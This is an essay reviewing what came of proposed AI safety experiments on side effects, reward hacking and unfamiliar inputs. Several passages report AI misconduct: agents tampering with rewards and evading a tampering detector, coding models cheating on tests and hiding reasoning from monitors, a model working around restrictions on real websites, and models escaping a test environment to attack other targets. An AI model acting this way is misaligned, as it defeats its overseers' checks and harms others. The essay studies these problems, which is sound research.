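1. Let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and record what it sees.
2. Train a network to compress each view into a single number, and use that number as the auxiliary reward.
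3. Spend a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this reward from different situations.
4. Train the agent on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that ability, and gradually make the penalty stronger.

The auxiliary reward therefore contained no information about green cells. The table compares the result with that of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column is for the simple penalty on every changed cell.

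| Task | Side effects of AUP, relative to no penalty | Reward of AUP, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Much less damage, but less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Less damage, but less reward |
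| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP did best where the world changed by itself. On the three static tasks, the simple penalty was at least competitive at preventing damage, because only the agent could change a green cell. But it penalized moving a crate, which the agent could put back, as heavily as destroying a pattern.

Two of the four agents earned more reward with AUP than without it, contrary to Wainwright and Eckersley's speculation that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty also helped the agents learn faster.

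Most of these tests used the same levels as the training, eight at a time, which is less demanding than what Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Turner and colleagues also tried a version that put every episode on a new level, as that proposal required. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but every AUP setting they tried with new levels still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty, and one did so without losing reward.

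The results varied widely between experiments and settings. In a second experiment on the easiest task, AUP with its default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the first. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results, although more had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

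### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated worlds for safe exploration, in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 worlds with hazards and nine hazard-free ones for debugging. The hazards are forbidden areas, fragile objects, pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. In each world, one of three simulated robots (a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a place, press a button or push a box. The software rearranges the world at the start of every episode.

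Safety Gym's fragile objects are called vases, but it doesn't test whether an agent avoids disturbing them without being told to, which was the point of the vase proposal. Where vases count towards safety, the agent receives an explicit cost signal for touching them. A few of the worlds contain a vase that the agent can hit without penalty, but hitting it doesn't affect the safety scores.

Ray and colleagues wanted safety researchers to adopt constrained RL, in which the designer sets a limit on harm instead of a price for it. In their experiments, the agent had to solve

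$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le 25,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, and the cost $c_t$ is 1 at every step on which the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. OpenAI explained the advantage with a self-driving car that earns money for trips and pays a fine for collisions. With a fixed fine, reckless driving may be profitable. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of collisions, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

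The baseline results show how much this reduced performance. All figures are averages over the 18 worlds, relative to an ordinary agent trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. TRPO is a similar algorithm, the "Lagrangian" versions adjust the penalty during training, and CPO is an earlier method for constrained RL.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the safety limit | Unsafe steps during training |
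|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly kept to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. With the four-legged robot they earned almost nothing, although unconstrained agents learned to walk well. The same network design could therefore learn to avoid the dangers in most of the worlds, but agents that did so often failed at the task.

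The limit is also far from what Amodei and colleagues meant by a catastrophe. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout a training run of ten million steps would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that algorithms of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, whereas Amodei and colleagues had wanted, in 2016, agents that could foresee a disaster.

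The two lines of work also disagreed. Critics objected that constrained RL only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function and may leave something out. Ray and colleagues replied that people could teach an agent the costs by giving feedback, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They also criticized methods that require every action to be reversible, since these rule out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues had raised the same objection with their omelette example, which is why they used a penalty instead of a strict requirement.

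### What happened to the worlds afterwards

OpenAI has archived its Safety Gym repository. Researchers at Peking University have rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, which runs on the maintained successor to Gym. Robotics researchers have also made suites, such as safe-control-gym, which *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* presents as a common test for methods from reinforcement learning and control engineering. Safe exploration has thus become an ordinary research topic in robotics, where it clearly costs money when an agent breaks things while learning.

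SafeLife attracted some further work. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's own side-effect signal to train a separate "safety agent" whose caution was meant to carry over to other tasks and settings. Amodei and colleagues had suggested something similar, reasoning that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. But this transfer took place within SafeLife, and the safety agent learned from a signal that measured the damage.

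Turner's interest shifted from agents that break objects to agents that seek power. The two problems are closely related because an agent that gains power becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and AUP also penalises that increase in ability. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the SafeLife experiments.

Nobody appears to have taken the later steps of the vase proposal. No published work trains a robot with one of these penalties in a real room full of breakable objects, or shows a penalty learned in a toy world working in an unrelated application. Turner and colleagues identified some of the obstacles in 2020. In some environments the agent has no way to do nothing, and it may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals don't capture.

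### Did side effects become a real problem?

Side effects and unsafe exploration did occur outside simulated worlds, though mostly in software. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations for practical reasons unconnected with any research agenda from 2016.

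These cases only partly resemble the vase example. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so it had at least some sign that it should not go on. A robot that breaks a vase has no information that anybody minds. A better general measure of damage would not necessarily help an agent heed such a sign.

Anthropic's response was to cut off internet access, which limits what an agent can reach. This is an old idea in computer security and doesn't come from impact penalties either. No developer is known to use relative reachability or AUP in a deployed system.

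The idea does survive in research on language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, took the formula for AUP and replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models. Each overseer scores the action that the agent proposes and a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores. They also addressed the problem of choosing $\lambda$, by adjusting it after every action:

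$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the user will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 5%, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

In tests on software repairs and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. Overman and Bayati credit AUP as the inspiration. But their method needs someone to notice the harm afterwards and overseers who have some idea of what to object to, while AUP was meant to work without either.

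That difference may explain why the original penalties were used so little. They were designed for agents that had no information about what people value. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people could teach an agent which side effects to avoid, but Krakovna and colleagues doubted that an agent would learn a general rule that way and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Language models, however, learn a great deal about what people object to from text, and developers then train them further on human judgements. Asking such a model whether an action would upset someone is easier than calculating how many states of the world the action makes unreachable.

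### Verdicts

The vase experiment was **built as proposed**. SafeLife supplied random levels, a simple goal and fragile objects that did not affect the reward, and Turner and colleagues showed that an agent could learn to do less damage to them. This verdict covers only the toy experiment, which Amodei and colleagues had called a starting point. The problem of side effects turned out to matter, and the experiment has contributed to research, but so far no one has reported that it made a system in use safer.

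The suite of catastrophes was **built in changed form**. Safety Gym's random layouts and common benchmark match the proposal, and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the proposal and the Safety Gym paper. But its dangers are all physical obstacles, forbidden areas or wrong buttons, and the agents learn about them by running into them thousands of times. Safety Gym gave robotics researchers a common way to compare algorithms, but it did not produce an architecture that foresees disasters, and its baseline agents mostly stayed safe by giving up much of the task.

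## What came of the experiments on reward hacking?

To study reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues wanted more realistic versions of the delusion box, a thought experiment from 2011. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau had imagined a box that every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. The agent can leave the box alone and see the world as it is, or program the box to show a perfect reward at every step.

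Ring and Orseau argued that an ideal RL agent would do exactly that. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent thinks its world contains a delusion box with probability $p$, and it expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ from honest work. Trying to use the box earns it at least $p$. Honest work earns it $\bar{r}$ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The agent will therefore use the box once

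$$p > p\,\bar{r} + (1-p), \quad \text{that is, once} \quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

They reached the same conclusion about a goal-seeking agent, which can make the box show that it has achieved its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent, which can use the box to make its observations trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from a screen it has programmed itself.

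These were arguments about idealised agents that no computer could run. Amodei and colleagues complained that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, and they wanted experiments in which it occurred. Researchers could attach a delusion box to any simulated world, but they thought it would be more valuable to create worlds where the box was "a natural and integrated part of the dynamics". In a rich enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might bend the light around it to distort what it sees. They wanted learning methods that would pursue the real objective in many such worlds, however the delusion boxes arose.

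### Two loopholes in DeepMind's gridworlds

The first attempt was small, consisting of two tasks in DeepMind's gridworlds that test for what Leike and colleagues called reward gaming. In one of them, the boat race, an agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile. This loophole comes from the video game CoastRunners.

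The other task contains a delusion box. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto a particular cell, it puts a bucket over its head and all the plants look watered. A hidden score counts the plants that are actually watered.

Both of the RL algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to move back and forth in the boat race instead of completing laps, and to wear the bucket in the garden, which made every tomato look watered. This confirmed the theory, but the designers had added the bucket as one special cell, whereas the 2016 proposal had asked for environments where the means of distorting perception arises from the physics of the world.

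Leike and colleagues also acknowledged that the test might seem unfair. An agent that knows only its reward can't tell whether the bucket is a trick or an ingenious way of watering. To do the right thing, it would need other information about what its designers want.

### REALab and decoupled approval

DeepMind came much closer to the proposal in November 2020. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) described a platform for 3D worlds in which an agent walks around and collects apples. In an ordinary simulation, the agent can't touch the channel that delivers its reward. In REALab, the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks in the same world as the apples, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own reward.

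Kumar and colleagues thought it important that this tampering come from the physics and not from special rules. In their test task, small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An ordinary RL agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the platform to test a remedy. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating. At each step:

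1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other.
3. It learns only from the rating, and only about the action it asked about.

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for walking to an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but pushing a block adds 10 to the next rating. An agent that asks about the action it is taking sees a 1 for the apple and a 10 for the block, so it learns to push blocks. Now suppose the agent draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and half the actions it takes are pushes. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. The apple averages 6 and the block 5, so the agent still learns to prefer the apple.

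In general, the rating that the agent sees is

$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'},$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's honest rating of action $k$ in situation $s$, and $c_{s'}$ is the distortion that results from the action the agent actually took. Because the agent chose $k$ independently, the distortion favours no particular $k$, and on average it cancels out of the learning.

The table gives the results for the apple task. Uesato and colleagues tried approval with two standard kinds of RL algorithm, Q-learning and policy gradients.

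| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with a reward it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent with no reason to tamper knocks into the blocks by accident, and the best decoupled agent hit them no more often than that. But most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. With Q-learning, approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling then cut it to 12%.

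The tampering detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering, penalise it and end the episode. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

The experiment favored decoupled approval in two ways. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so the supervisor was nearly perfect. The method also assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally, which would be false if an agent persuaded its supervisor to like one particular action.

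REALab also fell short of the proposal. An agent could collect apples without discovering the blocks, so the researchers had to place them close enough for it to find. This meant the blocks were hardly an integrated part of the task. The agent could corrupt its reward but not its observations. Kumar and colleagues had also built REALab on an internal DeepMind simulator, so other groups would have had to rebuild it.

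REALab has clear links to earlier work. Laurent Orseau co-wrote both the delusion-box paper and the gridworlds paper, and three of the gridworlds researchers also worked on REALab. Kumar and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* (2016), but they credit many of their design choices to Botworld, a simulated world that Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI published in 2014. Decoupled approval builds on an idea that Paul Christiano wrote about in 2014. DeepMind might therefore have built something like REALab without *Concrete Problems*.

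### Reward hacking without a purpose-built world

Meanwhile, researchers were running into examples by accident. In April 2020, Victoria Krakovna and eight colleagues at DeepMind, including Uesato and Kumar, drew on these cases in an article on what they called specification gaming. Rogero (2026) retells some of them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI. A boat drove in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer would think it had grabbed the ball. A simulated body exploited a bug to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk.

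None of these cases needed a delusion box. But they were mostly curiosities, and an engineer who noticed one could correct the reward and start again.

This changed when developers began to use RL to train language models to write software. The model receives a program and a task, and it earns a reward if its work passes automated tests. It can also access surrounding files, which may include the tests or a finished solution. Amodei and colleagues had asked for something similar, a rich environment with unintended ways to fake success, but developers built these environments to teach models to program.

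In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. METR, which tests AI models independently, found that the models understood what users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked about it. In one of METR's tests, reproduced by Rogero, the model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had intended.

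The models had some sign that they should stop, as Claude did when it took unintended actions on real websites, so a better description of the goal might not have helped.

By 2026, cheating was making it hard to measure what models could do. METR estimates how long a software task, measured by the time a human needs for it, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran an automated audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 Max runs and found that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working it out.

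*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) and *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) both reported experiments in November 2026. Gui cut off the network and deleted later versions of the code to remove the answers, but nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's history and then across the whole disk. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and Gui had selected difficult tasks, so they are probably rarer in everyday work.

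Vaid studied how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still used it. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

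According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards during training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Jonathan Uesato, who had led the work on decoupled approval, co-wrote the paper.

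The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and several other targets. The models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

The trend may not continue. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

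### The remedies of 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible remedies. The most widely used, and the least novel, is "careful engineering", which means fixing bugs and isolating the agent from its reward. Rogero found general agreement that environments with fewer loopholes lead to less cheating. But Amodei and colleagues took this idea from computer security, and coding companies would have patched their tests without the agenda.

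"Reward pretraining" means training a reward function in advance, so that the agent can't influence it. Developers now train reward models, but these create new loopholes. OpenAI made one to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them. Learning a reward from data was also an older idea than the agenda, which cited earlier work on it.

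Three other suggestions don't appear among the current remedies in Rogero's survey:

- **Adversarial reward functions** would actively search for behaviour that the agent rates highly and a person would not.
- **Reward capping** limits how much an agent can earn. This would do little for a coding agent whose reward is simply pass or fail, since cheating earns it no more than an honest solution does.
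- **Multiple rewards** combine several measures, so that an agent has to deceive all of them at once.

Some of these are ordinary design choices, so developers may use them without announcing it. There is no good evidence that anyone adopted them because of the 2016 list.

"Trip wires" have a closer modern counterpart. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that evaluates the work, and measured how often the models took them. The benchmark tests models but doesn't stop them in use. Planting a weakness to catch intruders is another old practice in computer security.

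Two of today's main remedies are missing from the list because they depend on language. Developers can monitor the notes a model writes while it reasons, where cheating is often explicit. They can also use "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that when it cheats it is following instructions rather than learning to defy them. Anthropic had some success with this, although researchers don't fully understand why it works and have found gaps.

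Monitoring has the same problem as REALab's tampering detector. Rogero cites 2025 research in which models penalised for suspicious notes learned to hide their reasoning and kept cheating. Uesato and colleagues had demonstrated the basic problem five years earlier in REALab, using two blocks and some apples. This may be REALab's most useful result, though nothing shows that the later researchers learned of the problem from it.

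### Was the test bed needed?

Reward hacking was an excellent choice of problem. It has since distorted measurements, taken up developers' time and led to a real attack on another company. Most of the people who encountered it were trying to train or test AI systems that program better, and the proposed test bed played a much smaller part. The test bed was meant to produce reward hacking when it was rare, but within a decade it was common in systems built for other purposes.

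One can object that somebody had to name the problem first. The terms and examples of 2016 gave later researchers a way to see what a boat going in circles has in common with a program that tampers with its tests. Otherwise, each case might have looked like a separate bug. Researchers today use the agenda's term, and Uesato's career shows that some of the expertise also carried over.

This is a good argument for writing the agenda but a weaker one for building the worlds. It is also easy to overstate, because people notice an impossible score whatever they call it. Gui came across the cheating while looking for hard training tasks.

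Çağatan and Zhao (2026) offer a better defence of small environments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They argue that researchers still lack controlled settings in which to produce reward hacking on demand, because the most capable models are too expensive and too secret to retrain. They therefore converted DeepMind's gridworlds into text and gave them to language models.

In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini collected 13.3 points of visible reward but only 3.4 on the hidden score. In the boat race, it got stuck moving between two cells. However, the models received no description of their goal, so confusion may explain some of these results. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but another model scored 48 without that instruction.

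They then trained smaller models by RL in these worlds and could follow the whole process. The visible reward rose while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell, because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never found the safe one. Nobody outside the big companies could have run this experiment on a leading model. It is uncertain whether the result holds for such models, since the largest model trained here was small by current standards.

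### Verdicts

The delusion-box project was **built in changed form**. REALab let agents tamper with their reward through the physics of a simulated world, and decoupled approval was a training method that resisted this tampering. But the agents tampered only with their reward, not their perceptions, and the experiments covered a few apple-collecting tasks instead of a wide range of worlds. Coding environments later superseded REALab as test beds. Reward hacking turned out to be an important problem, but REALab contributed little beyond an early demonstration that agents learn to evade detectors.

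The same verdict applies, with less confidence, to MIRI's proposal for Atari-like games with deliberate glitches. The boat race shares the core of the idea: a simple game with a known loophole and a hidden score. But Leike and colleagues cited MIRI's agenda only as one of several that had inspired work on technical problems, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

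## What came of the projects on unfamiliar and hostile inputs?

The last two of the six projects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deal with distributional shift, and both involve speech. The paper reports, from first-hand experience of training speech recognisers, that a recogniser trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones, yet was often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions.

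"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser had to be well calibrated on this speech, even if it transcribed it poorly, without losing accuracy on the original data. The other project was a simulated world in which an RL agent has to act on what it hears and respond sensibly when it may have misheard, for example by moving closer to the speaker.

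Two later proposals dealt with inputs chosen to make a system fail. One was a contest organised by Google Brain, and the other was Paul Christiano's plan for training systems against their worst failures. Neither comes from the nine agendas, so they don't count towards the sixteen projects, but Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems* and helped design the contest.

### What calibration requires

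A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the words to which it gives a probability of 90%, about 90% should be correct. To measure this, one can sort the words into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of words in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

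Suppose a recogniser transcribes 1,000 words of clean speech. It is 95% confident in 800 of them and gets 760 right, and it is 60% confident in the other 200 and gets 120 right, so its calibration error is zero. On 1,000 words of noisy speech it reports the same confidence but gets only 480 of the 800 right (60%) and 60 of the 200 (30%), so the error rises to $0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.34$. Lowering the reported confidence to 60% and 30% would bring the error back to zero, but the recogniser would transcribe no more words correctly.

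Calibration isn't enough, though. A recogniser that gave every noisy word a confidence of 54% would also have a calibration error of zero, since it gets 540 of the 1,000 right, but nobody could tell from its scores which words to check.

### A baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Less than four months after the agenda, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took up a closely related problem and cited the agenda as a reason to care about it. Their method needs no extra training. A classifier gives each possible answer $k$ a score $z_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

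$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities and treated an input as suspicious if it was low.

The probabilities were a poor guide to confidence when taken literally. A network trained to read handwritten digits gave its top guess an average probability of 91% when shown random noise. But the probability was usually higher for real digits, so comparing probabilities helped tell digits from noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing.

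The speech test used a recogniser trained to identify the sounds in a standard set of English recordings. Adding noise from airports, restaurants, trains and other places more than doubled its errors. The method distinguished noisy recordings from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. Chinese speech was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 85%. The recogniser was more confident about Chinese, at 64% on average, than about English with any of the noises, at 52% to 60%.

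A second network handled noise much better, misidentifying 29.7% of the short slices of sound in the ordinary test recordings and 30.4% in the distorted ones. Because the noise hardly affected its answers, its confidence hardly changed either, and the average AUROC fell to 80%. Adding a network trained on artificial hiss raised this to 97%. An input can therefore be unfamiliar without causing the mistakes that were the 2016 proposal's main concern.

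Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test whether their speech recogniser could detect its own errors, because a transcription is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. They also did not test accents or make the recogniser well calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a recogniser that assigned 99% confidence to every correct word and 98% to every wrong one would get a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

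Their paper nevertheless started a field. It coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which still described the method as hard to beat as a general baseline five years later. Other methods beat it on particular tasks. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported cutting the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images. Later benchmarks used shifts that occur in practice. A Stanford-led group released WILDS in December 2020, which includes tissue samples from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras.

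### Larger training sets

Speech recognition improved mostly because developers stopped limiting themselves to a standard dataset. OpenAI trained its recogniser Whisper (2022) on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Whisper made about 55% fewer errors on other datasets than a model that did equally well on a standard set of audiobook recordings. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned this approach in 2016, noting that training on several kinds of data had already helped with speech in work that Dario Amodei had contributed to.

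Whisper can still fail silently, which the proposal was meant to prevent. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the transcriptions it checked contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. A user reading such a transcript sees fluent text, with no warning that part of it is invented.

The evidence on language models is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after further training to make it a useful assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, though it also got slightly fewer right (22% against 24%). OpenAI blamed tests that count only correct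 answers, because a model that guesses scores better on them than one that declines to answer. Scale alone evidently does not fix the problem, but training and scoring can make a large difference.

The second speech project would have studied what an agent should do about such doubts. No published work appears to have built the world Amodei and colleagues described, but the problem occurred in a real home in 2018, when an Amazon Echo sent out a recording of a couple's conversation. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) used this kind of mistake to explain why a system should be able to detect when it is uncertain. A home assistant that can't tell whom its owner named could then ask.

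### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues wanted systems that never make a confident mistake, even when someone is trying to cause one. Most earlier research on attacks allowed only tiny changes to the pixels of an existing picture. A system that withstands those changes may still fail if someone rotates the picture slightly. In September 2018, Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* therefore announced a contest that allowed any image, as long as people agreed on what it showed.

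The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably, and ordinary networks already did it perfectly on ordinary test photographs, so the contest would measure only the worst case. The proposed rules were:

1. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. It may abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary images and must get the rest right. Everyone can inspect its code and the trained network.
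2. Every few weeks, a review board selects promising defences and offers a small prize for breaking each one.
3. Attackers submit images of their own. If all the human judges see a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence is broken.
4. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize pool.

The organisers promised a large prize pool but left the amount to be decided later. They also planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, to make sure the task was feasible before opening the contest. The table shows some of the results from the contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Each figure is the classifier's accuracy after setting aside the 20% of images on which it was least confident.

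| Classifier | Date | Shifted and rotated images | Small changes to pixels | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without a defence | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Carnegie Mellon and Lehigh) | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| DeepMind's entry | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The boundary attack starts with an image that the classifier gets wrong and moves it step by step towards one that the classifier gets right, while ensuring that the classifier still misclassifies it. Jonathan Uesato, one of the two people who created DeepMind's entry, later led the work on decoupled approval.

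In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version". The last change to the contest's code came that September, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Their notice was still online in November 2025. There is no sign that the contest ever opened or that anyone won the main prize.

The organisers have given no public reason. They may have moved on to other work, since Tom Brown, the proposal's first author, was also the first author of the 2020 GPT-3 paper. The warm-up also gave only weak evidence that anyone could win, because Brown and colleagues had expected entries that were tailored to the three known attacks and would fail against others. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen recently published defences, although most of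 the inventors had tried to test their defences against attacks designed specifically to break them. Even if every defence had failed within days, the contest would have given the field a useful public record.

A later competition, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), resembled this one only in name. Entrants submitted programs that generate misleading images, and human judges scored how natural the images looked. The competition rewarded attackers and offered no prize for a classifier that withstood the attacks.

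### Christiano's plan to search for catastrophes

Christiano was concerned with failures so serious that even one would be too many. In a 2018 proposal, revised in January 2019, he suggested training an adversary to look for inputs that make a system behave catastrophically, then training the system on whatever the adversary finds. Researchers already used this method, called adversarial training, on image classifiers. He proposed combining it with mathematical verification and tools for seeing what a network is computing.

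Ordinary testing is a very weak guarantee against rare failures. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the plan at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, showed why in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in all $m$ tests and will then be used $n$ times in the same conditions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

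$$1 - \frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After 50,000 clean tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure in 100 million uses is 99.95%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 99 clean tests for every later use. An adversary helps because it searches for failures directly.

But an adversary can miss failures too. Christiano imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching, which is about $2^{25}$ seconds, would then find 25 failures, and a second year would find only one more. Some inputs are also impossible for an adversary to construct during training. In Christiano's example, a deceptive system behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has managed to factorise.

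His answer was to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it, such as "an input that contains the factors", and to penalise the system if it would misbehave in that situation. Hubinger called this relaxed adversarial training. It requires working out how a system would behave on an input that nobody has, so it depends on much better tools for looking inside networks.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

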